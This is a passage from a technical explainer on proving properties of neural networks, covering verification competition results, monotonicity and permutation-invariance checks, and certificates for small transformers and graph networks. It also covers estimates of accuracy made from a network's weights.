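If the bound is still too weak, the verifier can split the problem in two and bound each half separately, a method called branch and bound. Here, one split at x = 2 is enough, so the verifier doesn't have to search through all the pieces. Below 2, the second ReLU is off and ReLU(2x − 2) is at most x, so f is at most 1 + x, which is at most 3. Above 2, both ReLUs are on and f = 5 − x, which is also at most 3.

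### What verifiers can prove in 2026

The verifiers compete every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and a main track of 3,373 problems. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94 per cent, proving the specification in 1,982 of them and finding a violation in the other 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding tool, solved 3,108.

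The winner's results on a few of the benchmarks show how much the difficulty varies:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Safety of control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 12 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 |
| Medium image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 177 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |

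When researchers first studied the collision-avoidance problems, some runs took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all the problems, with a limit of 116 seconds for each.

The number of parameters is not a reliable measure of how hard a network is to verify. The specifications for the image classifiers cover only small changes to particular images, and many ReLUs stay on or stay off throughout such a small region. Monotonicity, by contrast, must hold across a network's whole domain. The control benchmark is a better comparison because its specifications cover every state in a bounded region, but its networks have at most six inputs.

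Even for small changes, some problems remain unsolved. One benchmark uses image classifiers trained to resist such changes and deliberately includes problems that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 problems.

Bugs in a verifier's code can also make its answers wrong. The organisers counted 94 incorrect results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, far more than any other tool. But it gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, and the designers of the vision-transformer benchmark had removed problems with easily found violations, so a false proof might go unnoticed. To guard against such errors, the searches for optimal sorting networks used a small program, itself proved correct, to check a record of the search. Ladner and colleagues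 name a similar requirement for neural network verifiers as a long-term goal.

### Proving that a network is monotone

Monotonicity relates two inputs rather than one, as an ordinary specification does, so we can check it by running two copies of the network side by side, on x and x′, where x′ is at least as large as x in every coordinate. The verifier then searches for a case where the second copy has the lower output. For f, x = 2 and x′ = 4 is such a case, with outputs 3 and 1.

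Until this year, the standard format for verification problems couldn't express properties that involve applying a network several times. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) presents a more expressive version with a precisely defined syntax and meaning. According to Ladner and colleagues, the new format can refer to several networks at once, so users can directly state a comparison between two copies of a network.

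Another approach is to examine slopes. A ReLU network is continuous, so it is monotone exactly when no linear piece slopes downwards in any input. The most direct check starts in one piece, computes the slopes there, finds the piece's boundaries, crosses each of them into a neighbouring piece, and repeats until it has visited every piece. Vincent and Schwager's *Reachable Polyhedral Marching* (2021) traverses ReLU networks in this way. The method gives an exact answer, but its running time grows with the number of pieces.

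Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, instead use mixed-integer programming to search for the smallest slope. Suppose we change the last term of f to get

g(x) = 1 + ReLU(2x − 2) − ReLU(x − 2).

The slope of g is 2s₁ − s₂, where each switch, s₁ or s₂, is 1 if its ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. The second ReLU is on only when x is above 2, where the first is on too. Constraints that tie each switch to its ReLU therefore rule out the slope of −1 that independent switches would allow. The smallest slope is then 0, so g is monotone. For f, the slope is 2s₁ − 3s₂, and the same calculation gives a smallest slope of −1, so f slopes downward somewhere.

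In a deeper network, the slope contains products of switches from different layers, which a linear optimiser can't handle directly. Liu and colleagues therefore divide the network into blocks with one hidden layer each and prove that every block is monotone. This is sufficient but not necessary, since a network that negates its input twice is monotone even though neither half is. They also penalise downward slopes at sampled points during training, and increase the penalty until the network can be certified.

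Bounding the slopes takes less computation than finding their exact minimum, but the result may be inconclusive. For g, treating the switches as independent puts the slope between −1 and 2, which leaves open whether g is monotone. Branch and bound can resolve this by splitting the inputs at x = 2. Below 2, the second switch is 0, so the slope is at least 0. Above 2, the first switch is 1, so the slope is at least 2 − 1 = 1. The slope is never negative, so g is monotone.

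### Repairing violations during training

When a verifier finds a violation, it returns a specific pair of inputs that can help correct the network. Sivaraman, Farnadi and colleagues (2020) use such pairs in COMET, a method they present in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*. An SMT solver searches for violating pairs during training, and the training algorithm uses them as additional examples. This brings the network closer to monotone but doesn't guarantee that no violations remain.

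COMET gets its guarantee from a second step, which changes the prediction instead of the network. One version replaces f(x) with the largest value of f on any input no larger than x. In our first example, this leaves the outputs up to x = 2 unchanged and returns 3 for larger x. The result is always monotone, because raising x can only add inputs to the set we maximise over. But each prediction requires an optimisation over part of the domain, and the certificate applies to the network and solver together, not the network alone.

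### A test for a single neuron

Some networks use curved activation functions, which have no linear pieces to inspect. Albool and Shoukry (2026), in *BernBRS*, study networks whose activations are Bernstein polynomials. On an interval rescaled to run from 0 to 1, such a polynomial of degree n is

q(t) = Σ c_i C(n, i) tⁱ (1 − t)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where the sum runs over i from 0 to n, the c_i are trained coefficients, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n.

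If the coefficients never decrease from one to the next, which takes n comparisons to check, the activation is monotone on the whole interval. This condition is enough because the slope of q is also a sum of this form, with coefficients n(c_{i+1} − c_i). The terms tⁱ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ⁱ are never negative between 0 and 1, so if no difference is negative, neither is the slope.

It can also reject a monotone activation. The coefficients 0, 2, 1, 3 decrease once, but the slope of their polynomial is 18t² − 18t + 6, which is never below 1.5. If the interval is split in half, the coefficients become 0, 1, 1.25, 1.5 on the left and 1.5, 1.75, 2, 3 on the right, and both lists pass. Albool and Shoukry prove that a fine enough subdivision always passes if it includes every point where the slope is zero, provided the second derivative is not zero at any of these points.

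They use the test to work backwards from a desired range of outputs to the inputs that can produce it. A monotone activation makes this easier because the inputs that produce a given range of outputs form a single interval, and the program can find the ends of that interval by repeated halving.

The test covers only one neuron. A network of monotone neurons can still have a falling output if some of its weights are negative. To prove the whole network monotone, one could combine the test with a check that no weight is negative, or use the test to tighten a bound on the network's slopes.

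### Do ordinary networks turn out to be monotone?

There is usually no reason to expect a network trained without constraints to be exactly monotone, even if the quantity it predicts is. Some recent evidence comes from the competition, where one benchmark has 50 problems that test monotonicity on 31 collision-avoidance networks. Four tools found a violation in all 50, and a fifth found one in 47.

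This isn't an estimate of how often trained networks fail. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of the benchmark, so it isn't known how its designers chose the inputs or the problems. A single violating pair is also enough to decide a problem, even if the drop in output is tiny and such pairs are very rare.

Another benchmark gives the opposite result. It contains networks for computer systems, including some that estimate how many records a database query will return. Some of its 194 problems require a larger input to give a larger output, and α,β-CROWN proved the specification in all 194. So exact monotonicity can be proved for some trained networks, but each one has to be checked.

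### Proving permutation invariance

We can also use two copies of a network to check whether the order of its inputs affects its output. We give one copy the original input and the other a reordered version, subtract one output from the other, and use a verifier to try to prove that the difference is always zero. The combined network is about twice the size of the original.

There are n! ways to order n inputs, but if all inputs have the same range, two proofs are enough to show that no reordering changes the output. One proves that swapping the first two inputs never changes the output, and the other proves the same for moving the last input to the front. These are enough because every reordering is some sequence of these two operations.

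The saving is smaller if we allow a tolerance. Suppose we prove that swapping any two neighbours in a list of n inputs changes the output by at most m, which takes n − 1 proofs. Any reordering takes at most n(n − 1)/2 such swaps, the number needed to reverse the list, so the output may change by up to m times that number. The bound is 6m for four inputs and 45m for ten.

The assumption often has to allow some tolerance. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) discusses the related property that a network's output doesn't depend on a secret part of its input, and notes that trained networks typically violate the exact version by a margin too small to matter. Permutation invariance has the same problem. For example, a trained sum with weights 1 and 1.001 is not exactly invariant, but swapping two inputs between 0 and 100 changes it by at most 0.1.

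Running two copies of the network also loosens the bounds. Take a network that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) for inputs between 0 and 1. Swapping x₁ and x₂ doesn't change the output. But if a verifier bounds the two ReLUs separately, even the best linear bounds only show that the two copies' outputs differ by at most 1/2. To prove that the outputs are equal, the verifier has to use the fact that both ReLUs always receive the same number, or split into cases.

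Mukhopadhyay and colleagues therefore developed a method specifically for permutation invariance. It passes information about the possible values forwards and backwards through the layers, and they found it more efficient than applying a general verifier to two copies of the network. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, similarly credit its performance on the new multi-network problems to its ability to track relations between values as well as the range of each value.

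### A network that counts satisfied clauses

All these methods can take exponential time, and probably no method can avoid this in every case. Wurm shows that checking monotonicity is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, as is checking whether a comparator network sorts. The monotonicity result was already known from work on rules extracted from networks, but Wurm's proof gives an explicit construction that uses only ReLUs.

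The construction starts with a logical formula made of m clauses, each containing three terms joined by "or". A term is a variable or its negation, and a solution must make every clause true. The network has one input z for each variable and computes the following:

1. For each variable, 2 ReLU(z − 1/2) − 2 ReLU(z − 1). This is 0 up to z = 1/2, rises to 1 at z = 1, and then stays there. A mirrored expression represents the negation, which is 1 up to z = 0 and falls to 0 at z = 1/2.
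2. For each clause, the sum of its three terms, capped at 1.
3. The sum of all the clause values.

On an input made of zeros and ones, every term is 0 or 1, so the output is the number of true clauses. Any other input can be rounded to zeros and ones by changing each number above 1/2 to 1 and the rest to 0. If a clause is false after rounding, all three of its terms were already 0 before rounding, so it contributed nothing. If a clause is true after rounding, it contributes 1, and it contributed at most 1 before. Rounding therefore never lowers the output.

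For example, suppose the formula is the single clause "a or b or c" and the input is 0.7, 0.6, 0. The three terms are 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so the output is 0.6. Rounding the input to 1, 1, 0 raises the output to 1.

The maximum over all real inputs is therefore always reached at some binary string. If the specification is that the output never exceeds m − 1, the construction guarantees that the binary strings are a sufficient test set for this network. This is a zero-one principle for a neural network that is neither monotone nor made of comparators. The network fails the specification exactly when the formula has a solution, and the failing strings are the solutions. Restricting the inputs to zeros and ones makes the test set finite, but with 100 variables it still contains 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, strings.

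A small addition turns this into a question about monotonicity. Let v be ReLU(output − (m − 1)), which lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 on every solution, and 0 everywhere if the formula has no solution. Wurm adds one more input t, between 0 and 1, and a final node that computes ReLU(v − t). If v is always 0, the final output is always 0, which is monotone in t. If v is 1 somewhere, raising t from 0 to 1 at that point lowers the output from 1 to 0. So the network is monotone in t exactly when the formula has no solution.

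If a ReLU network is not monotone, there is always a short proof that it isn't. The proof lists which ReLUs are on in each of the two copies of the network, which leaves a linear problem that a computer can solve quickly. Networks with sigmoids have no such finite list of cases. Wurm shows that checking their monotonicity is at least as hard as deciding whether a statement about polynomials holds for all real numbers, which researchers believe is harder than any co-NP problem. This helps explain why existing monotonicity checkers either handle only piecewise linear networks or sometimes fail to reach an answer.

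These are worst-case results, and verifiers often do much better. Four tools solved all 100 networks in one competition benchmark. The networks encode random formulas with up to 100 variables, and half of the formulas have a solution.

### Who pays for the assumption

A theorem that reduces an infinite domain to a few tests doesn't necessarily reduce the total work. If a network is known to be monotone, two evaluations bound its output on a box. But proving monotonicity may take exponential time, and Wurm shows that it is exactly as hard, in the sense of complexity theory, as proving such a bound directly. For a single specification on a single box, it usually makes more sense to run the verifier on the specification itself than to prove the assumption first.

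Proving monotonicity is more worthwhile when we need many bounds, because one proof covers them all. At the speeds that Fingerhut and colleagues measured on their eight-layer networks, enclosing the outputs for 10,000 boxes would take about two seconds with the two-pass method and twelve hours with α-CROWN. The proof would therefore save time overall even if it took several hours. The saving lasts only until someone retrains the network, since any change to the weights may invalidate the proof.

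Building the assumption into the architecture avoids this problem. Checking that no weight is negative takes one comparison per weight, so a computer can check a million weights in a fraction of a second and repeat the check after every training run. Wurm considers both this approach and repairing violations during training reasonable responses to the hardness result. The sign check is consistent with that result because it isn't designed to recognise every monotone network. The designer avoids the hard cases by excluding some acceptable networks, and so loses accuracy or flexibility instead of spending more computing time.

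## Can sequences with three distinct tokens certify a transformer?

A transformer that returns the largest of four tokens from a vocabulary of 64 has about 16.8 million possible inputs. If its only layer is an attention layer, testing it on sequences with at most three distinct tokens is enough to prove that it answers correctly on most of the others. The proof relies only on the form of softmax attention, so its assumption holds whatever weights training produces. The network doesn't have to be monotone or ignore the order of its inputs.

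### What the network computes

Gross and colleagues trained each of their 151 transformers on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5 per cent of all possible sequences. Each network has one attention head and no ReLU layers. It scores every possible answer from 0 to 63 and returns the highest-scoring one. Each score is the sum of the attention head's output and a contribution from the last token that bypasses attention.

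The weights show that the trained networks find the maximum by attending more to larger tokens. When a token increases by 1, its attention weight before normalisation grows by a factor of about 3.4, almost regardless of the last token. The head then copies the tokens that receive the most attention into the answer. If a sequence contains one 50 and three 49s, the 50 receives about 53 per cent of the attention. With three 48s instead, it receives about 80 per cent. The hardest sequences are therefore those whose other tokens are only slightly smaller than the largest.

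When run on every sequence, the networks have an average accuracy of 0.9992, or about 13,000 wrong answers per network. Since the networks make errors, Gross and colleagues prove lower bounds on accuracy rather than full correctness.

### Why three distinct tokens are enough

Let m be the largest token in a sequence and q the last one. For any wrong answer c, the gap is the score of c minus the score of m. The network is right exactly when the gap is negative for every c.

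Suppose for now that position doesn't matter. With q, m and c fixed, let w(t) be the attention weight of token t before normalisation. Let v(t) be the gap that token t would contribute if it received all the attention, and let d be the direct contribution of the last token. Then

gap = d + (w(t₁)v(t₁) + … + w(t₄)v(t₄)) / (w(t₁) + … + w(t₄)).

This expression is awkward because changing one token changes the share of attention that all the others receive. But the denominator is positive, so multiplying by it doesn't change the sign of the gap. The result is

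r(t₁) + r(t₂) + r(t₃) + r(t₄), where r(t) = w(t)(v(t) + d).

Each position now contributes one term, which depends on no other position except through the fixed values of q and m.

Take the sequence 17, 50, 23, 8. Its sum is r(17) + r(50) + r(23) + r(8). Now replace the 23 with a second 17, or the 17 with a second 23:

- 17, 50, 17, 8 has the sum 2r(17) + r(50) + r(8).
- 23, 50, 23, 8 has the sum 2r(23) + r(50) + r(8).

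The original sum is exactly halfway between these two, so if both are negative, it is negative too. The same holds for every wrong answer c, so a network that is right on both sequences is also right on 17, 50, 23, 8.

Gross and colleagues call a sequence pure if it contains at most three distinct tokens: the largest, the last and one other. The remaining places in a longer sequence may hold many different tokens, but filling them all with whichever of those tokens has the largest r can't lower the sum, so the worst case is always a pure sequence. The worst token can depend on c, so the network has to be right with each token in turn.

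### Dealing with position

These transformers use position only slightly. Removing its effect on attention changes the average accuracy from 0.9992 to 0.9993, but a proof still has to account for position.

Position i multiplies the attention weight of its token by a positive factor p_i and adds a small contribution of its own to the gap. This contribution could make different tokens the worst choice in different places. Gross and colleagues avoid this by replacing every positional contribution with the largest one. Attention takes a weighted average, which can't exceed its largest entry, so the replacement can't make the gap look better than it is. The largest contribution then becomes part of d, and the term for position i is p_i r(t_i). Since p_i is positive, the same token is the worst choice in every free place.

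The order of the tokens still matters. Suppose a pure sequence contains a fixed number of copies of a third token t. Replacing the largest token m with t at position i changes the sum by p_i(r(t) − r(m)). The worst arrangement has t where p_i is largest if r(t) is greater than r(m), and where p_i is smallest otherwise, so checking these two arrangements covers all the others. Gross and colleagues reach the same two arrangements by a longer argument that swaps tokens in pairs.

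### Why the argument stops at one layer

The proof fails if a ReLU layer follows the attention head. Suppose attention gives equal weight to all four positions and averages the numbers 5^t, where t is the token at each position. In exact arithmetic, this average determines which tokens are present and how often, because no token can occur more than four times. A wide enough ReLU layer can map each average to any answer, so it can give the right answer for every sequence except 17, 50, 23, 8 and its reorderings. Those sequences have four distinct tokens, so the network is right on every pure sequence, and its errors are the same kind of hidden bump that defeats testing in general.

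With a second attention layer, the sum no longer separates into one independent term per position. The layer's inputs already mix several tokens, so changing one token can change the terms at every later position.

### From pure sequences to an accuracy bound

There are 178,816 combinations of a largest token, a last token, a third token and a number of copies of the third token. That is on the order of 64³, compared with 64⁴ sequences. For sequences of twenty tokens, there are about 1.6 million combinations and about 1.3 × 10³⁶ sequences.

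The program checks each combination, then counts the sequences that the successful checks cover. Suppose the largest token is 50, the last is 8, and two of the first three places hold smaller tokens. There are 50 possible smaller tokens and three ways to choose their places, which gives 3 × 50² = 7,500 sequences. If 45 of the 50 tokens pass the check, the network is provably right on at least 3 × 45² = 6,075 of them.

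A failed check doesn't prove that the network is wrong, because the check exaggerates the effect of position. It also takes the worst wrong answer separately for the direct contribution and for each token's contribution through attention, even if these answers differ. This avoids looping over all wrong answers in each case.

The resulting bound is 0.9531 on average, about 4.6 percentage points below the true accuracy. Computing it takes about 2²⁵ arithmetic operations, about four million times fewer than the 2⁴⁷ needed to run the network on every sequence. Much of this reduction comes from computing the network's attention weights and contributions once and storing them in tables.

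The same method works on longer sequences. Gross and colleagues proved average accuracies of at least 94.1 per cent for five tokens, 91.4 per cent for ten and 88.4 per cent for twenty, in under two minutes. Testing every sequence of twenty tokens would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. The true accuracy for twenty tokens is about 99.5 per cent, but this figure is estimated from sampling and has not been proved.

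### Shorter proofs and monotone attention

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies in all. Most of them are shorter than the one above and prove less:

| Method | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Check pure sequences | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 |
| Group the smaller tokens | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Group them and simplify the attention table | 2²² | 0.675 |
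| Group them and simplify attention and the direct contribution | 2²¹ | 0.610 |
| Group them, without the averaging step | 2²¹ | 0.349 |
| Group them and use the cheapest bound on attention | 2²¹ | 0.316 |

The networks are so small that the last five methods take similar numbers of operations. The differences between them would matter more for a larger vocabulary or wider vectors.

Grouping removes the need to check each third token separately. The proof uses a minimum distance g and treats all tokens at least g below the largest as one group. It then combines the highest attention weight in the group with the worst contribution in the group, even if they belong to different tokens. It counts any sequence with a token less than g below the largest as wrong. With g = 5 throughout, this rule alone would count about 23 per cent of all sequences as wrong.

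Attention increases monotonically with token size, so the highest weight in the group belongs to the token exactly g below the largest. At g = 5, that token's weight is about 1/480 of the largest token's, so even a very pessimistic estimate of the group's contribution has little effect. If some small token received a lot of attention, the bound could be useless.

However, the proof does not assume that attention is monotone, because the program looks up the highest weight in the group. If attention were not monotone, the guaranteed accuracy would be lower, but the guarantee would still be true. The researchers' understanding of the network helped them choose an effective proof, but a mistake in that understanding could not have made the proof invalid.

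The averaging step accounts for parts of the gap that cancel. Suppose one part equals y and another equals −y, where y ranges from 0 to 10. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate maximums gives 10. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by averaging one part over the variables that the other part doesn't share, then moving that average to the other part before taking maximums. This correction is exact in the example, and in the networks it raises the guaranteed accuracy from 0.349 to 0.702.

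### How small errors produce an empty bound

The attention weights come from a 64-by-64 table, with one row for each possible last token and one column for each token that may receive attention. This table is a sum of simple tables, each the product of a column and a row. The largest simple table has a size of about 7,800, and the next about 13. In the largest, all rows are nearly the same and the values rise from left to right, so a single list of 64 rising numbers describes almost everything that attention does.

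Using this list instead of the full table leaves only a small error. But the full table is a product of several matrices of trained weights, and multiplying them requires much of the computation that a shorter proof is meant to avoid. The alternative is to simplify each matrix before multiplying and then bound the combined error.

That bound has to cover the worst combination. For example, each entry in a product of four matrices might be a sum of 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 terms of equal size. If the signs of the terms are unrelated, most of the terms cancel and the sum is typically about 181 times the size of one term, but if all the signs agree, it is 32,768 times that size. A proof that doesn't use any information about the signs has to allow for the larger figure, which is about 181 times too large when the signs are unrelated.

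In the trained networks, simplifying each matrix separately also gave an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee trivial. A crude bound on the last token's direct contribution had a similar effect. One such proof guarantees an accuracy of only 0.0000034, or about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences.

Gross and colleagues suspect that this obstacle will be common. A network's errors may cancel for no reason that can be stated briefly, and then there may be no short proof that they cancel. The researchers suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with guarantees about typical behaviour.

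### Modular addition as numerical integration

Overlapping groups of researchers later applied the same approach to networks with ReLU layers. Each proof uses a regularity that the researchers found in a particular kind of trained network, and none uses pure sequences.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers that add two numbers from 0 to 58 and return the remainder after division by 59. Attention is constant in these networks, so a layer of 512 ReLUs does the non-linear part of the work. The researchers found that the layer approximates an integral:

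∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π and k is a multiple of 2π/59. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron provides one rectangle under the curve. Its weights determine the angle φ at which it evaluates the curve and the width of its rectangle. The network adds up such sums for a handful of values of k.

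To bound the error, Yip and colleagues first separate out the linear part of the ReLU. The remaining curve is never steeper than 2, so the height of a rectangle can differ from the curve by at most twice the horizontal distance. Adding up these differences gives one bound that holds for all a, b and c. The bound can be computed in time proportional to the number of neurons, without running the network. The discussion of monotone networks uses the same smoothness argument, but applies it to the inputs instead of to an angle inside the network.

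In the main example, the bounds on the relative error range from 0.48 to 0.70, depending on k, while the actual errors are 0.03 to 0.05. The bounds are loose because they don't account for cancellation between rectangles that are too wide and neighbouring ones that are too narrow. They also apply only to the integral approximation inside the ReLU layer, so they don't guarantee any level of accuracy for the whole network. Testing all 59² = 3,481 pairs of inputs is easy, but Yip and colleagues were checking whether they understood the layer well enough to avoid doing so.

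In 100 of 151 networks trained from different starting points, the neurons' input and output frequencies always matched, as the explanation requires. In those 100 networks, the actual errors were below 0.1 for 82 per cent of network-frequency pairs.

### Group operations and approximate symmetry

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) gives accuracy bounds for a related task. Its main example uses the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, x and y, and must return x ⋆ y, the single rearrangement that has the same effect as applying one after the other. The network has one hidden layer of ReLUs and no attention.

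The trained networks were approximately symmetric. The score of a possible answer z depends mostly on the combination x⁻¹ ⋆ z ⋆ y⁻¹, where x⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes x. This combination equals the identity, the rearrangement that leaves everything in place, exactly when z is the correct answer.

If the symmetry were exact, one test would be enough. If the network is right when x and y are both the identity, then the score is highest when the combination is the identity, and by symmetry the same is true for all 14,400 pairs. Exact symmetry is the same type of assumption as commuting with thresholds, except that the transformations here are reversible.

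Because the symmetry is only approximate, the certificate needs more than one test. The program constructs an idealised network that has the symmetry exactly and calculates how far the correct answer's score is above the runner-up's. It then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. If the lead is too large for this difference to overturn, the real network is right on that pair.

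The method runs three times as fast as testing all pairs. It proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks that Wu and colleagues trained on this task. Explanations from earlier research did not lead to any useful bound. As with the maximum task, a wrong explanation can only weaken the bound, because the program checks the real weights before returning it.

### Estimates in place of proofs

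The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on the maximum task, now aims to accurately estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights, rather than to find a bound that holds in the worst case. Its researchers compare the estimate with what random sampling could achieve with the same amount of computation.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a reason for wanting this. Suppose a dangerous output requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so the output has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing it once would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs, but estimating the three probabilities separately takes only about three million. Knowing this structure makes it possible to estimate the frequency of a failure that no test has produced.

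ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. For example, suppose an analysis of the weights suggests that a network with n-bit inputs outputs 0 on average, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred random inputs. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic method would estimate it as 100/2ⁿ, because the tests change the estimate for only those hundred inputs. To estimate 1, it would need a structural reason for the other outputs to be 1 as well.

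The conjecture behind this work is the matching sampling principle. Averaging a network's output over N random inputs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. According to the principle, every architecture has a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as this sampling in about the same time, if given suitable advice about the network's structure. The advice must not be much longer than the list of weights. To prevent the advice from just containing the answer, the estimator is judged by its average error over a family of questions about the network.

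ARC has made progress on networks with random weights by passing summary statistics, such as means and correlations, from one layer to the next. In a later overview, ARC reports that this method estimates the average output of such networks more efficiently than sampling does. Trained networks are harder because training creates structure that the statistics may miss.

### Results on very small trained networks

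ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The researchers have spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and return the position of the second-largest. The numbers are random draws from a normal distribution.

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | Estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | far more efficient than sampling |
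| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | none as efficient as sampling |

The smallest network has no bias terms, so its answer depends only on the direction of the input (x₀, x₁). The plane divides into a few wedges on which the network is linear. In most wedges, the signs and sizes of the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the boundary between the network's two answers lies at a very small angle to the line x₀ = x₁, where the correct answer changes. This angle gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, close to the measured rate. Confirming this by sampling would take tens of thousands of inputs.

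This method examines every linear piece, so it can't scale to deeper networks. The researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the work for the 32-parameter network.

In the network with 432 parameters, the researchers identified what some of the 16 hidden neurons compute. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one. Others compute the largest number with one particular position left out, minus the latest number. The second-largest number can be found from these values. Leaving out a position lowers the maximum only if that position holds the largest number, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99 per cent accurate. But they could not explain most of the trained network's other neurons or control the errors in their approximations, so they have no competitive estimate of its accuracy.

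Sampling is hard to match here because ten thousand random lists would estimate the accuracy of 95.3 per cent with a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. ARC has published the problem as an open challenge and says that matching sampling on most of its larger networks would be a major breakthrough.

### What an estimate does not guarantee

The true accuracy can be above or below such an estimate, so the estimate is not a lower bound. The matching sampling principle limits the average error over many questions or many networks, but it allows a large error on a particular network, including the one somebody wants to use.

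The calculation may also rely on unproved assumptions, such as the independence of two quantities. In the example with three conditions, the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ is correct only if the conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher. ARC accepts that such assumptions can fail. Its researchers expect every failure to have a structural reason, and they expect that advice about that reason would correct the estimate. They don't yet have a general way to find or express such advice.

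Even an accurate estimate of a small failure rate doesn't show that there are no failures. If a network has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁸ still means it is wrong on more than a trillion of them. The rate also depends on how often each input occurs, and an attacker who can choose the inputs may make a rare failure common.

The program of Wu and colleagues returns a valid bound even if it receives a false explanation of the network. ARC does not require its estimators to check the explanation, arguing that accuracy on average over training runs is enough for its purposes. If the explanation is wrong for a particular network, the estimate can be wrong too, with no warning.

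## Can small graphs or short strings certify behaviour at every size?

Most certificates so far cover inputs of one fixed size, such as 16 wires or 20 tokens. Some networks accept graphs or strings of any size, and no list of tests can include every size. But many of these networks handle a larger input by repeating the same small computation more times, so we can check that computation once and use induction for the rest. If the stored values are correct at the start and every update keeps correct values correct, they will be correct after any number of updates.

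### A shortest-path network checked one step at a time

A graph consists of nodes and of edges that join pairs of nodes. Suppose every edge has a whole-number length from 1 to 5, and the network must return each node's distance from a source node s along the shortest path. The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds these distances by repeating one step. Let d_t(v) be the length of the shortest route from s to v with at most t edges, or infinity if there is no such route. Then

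d_{t+1}(v) = min(d_t(v), min over neighbours u of (d_t(u) + w(u, v))),

where w(u, v) is the length of the edge between u and v. A shortest path never visits a node twice, so in a graph with n nodes it has at most n − 1 edges, and n − 1 rounds are enough.

One of the networks that Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write carries out this algorithm. It is a graph neural network, which stores some numbers at each node and updates them in each round from the neighbours' numbers, using the same weights everywhere. This one stores a closeness c instead of a distance. The closeness starts at 4,096 at the source and at 0 everywhere else, and each round computes

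m_t(v) = max over neighbours u of (c_t(u) − w(u, v)),

c_{t+1}(v) = F(c_t(v), m_t(v)), where F(c, m) = ReLU(c) + ReLU(m − c).

The certificate needs one local condition, that F(c, m) = max(c, m) for all whole numbers c from 0 to 4,096 and m from −5 to 4,096. A computer can test all 16.8 million of these pairs in seconds.

It then follows by induction that c_t(v) = max(0, 4096 − d_t(v)) on every graph. This is true at the start, when the distance is 0 at the source and infinite elsewhere. If it is true after t rounds, every closeness lies between 0 and 4,096, and every c_t(u) − w(u, v) lies between −5 and 4,096. The next update therefore uses only pairs that the test covered, and it returns the larger of c and m. The larger closeness corresponds to the smaller distance, so the formula also holds after t + 1 rounds, regardless of the number of nodes.

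After enough rounds, the network returns 4,096 − c, which is the smaller of the true distance and 4,096. Its output at a node is therefore correct exactly when the true distance is at most 4,096. Along a path with edges of length 5, the 819th node after the source is at distance 4,095 and the 820th is at 4,100, so the first error should occur at the 820th. Bhattacharjee and colleagues predicted this before running the network, and the result matched. With edges of length 1, the first error occurred at the 4,097th node, also as predicted.

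The network had passed every earlier test on graphs with up to 200 nodes. Distances in such graphs are at most 199 × 5 = 995, so none of those tests could have revealed the limit. The network also outputs 4,096 for an unreachable node, so a user should treat this value as a warning.

The proof also requires that c is the only information the network carries from one round to the next. Bhattacharjee and colleagues confirmed this from the weights. The network has two active units, which affect the update only through their sum, and its other units are always zero. Without that check, the network could have a hidden unit that counts the rounds and changes the update after the thousandth, and testing F on all the pairs would not reveal it.

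### Mazes, genes and card numbers

The same approach certifies a network that finds distances in a maze. In each round, the network marks a free cell if the cell is the goal, already has a mark, or borders a marked cell. A cell's distance from the goal is the number of rounds it spends unmarked. A free cell may or may not be the goal, and it and its four neighbours may each be marked or unmarked, which gives 2 × 2⁵ = 64 cases. A wall is never the goal and never marked, so only its neighbours vary, which adds 2⁴ = 16 cases. Checking these 80 cases proves that after T rounds the network returns the smaller of the true distance and T, on every grid of any size.

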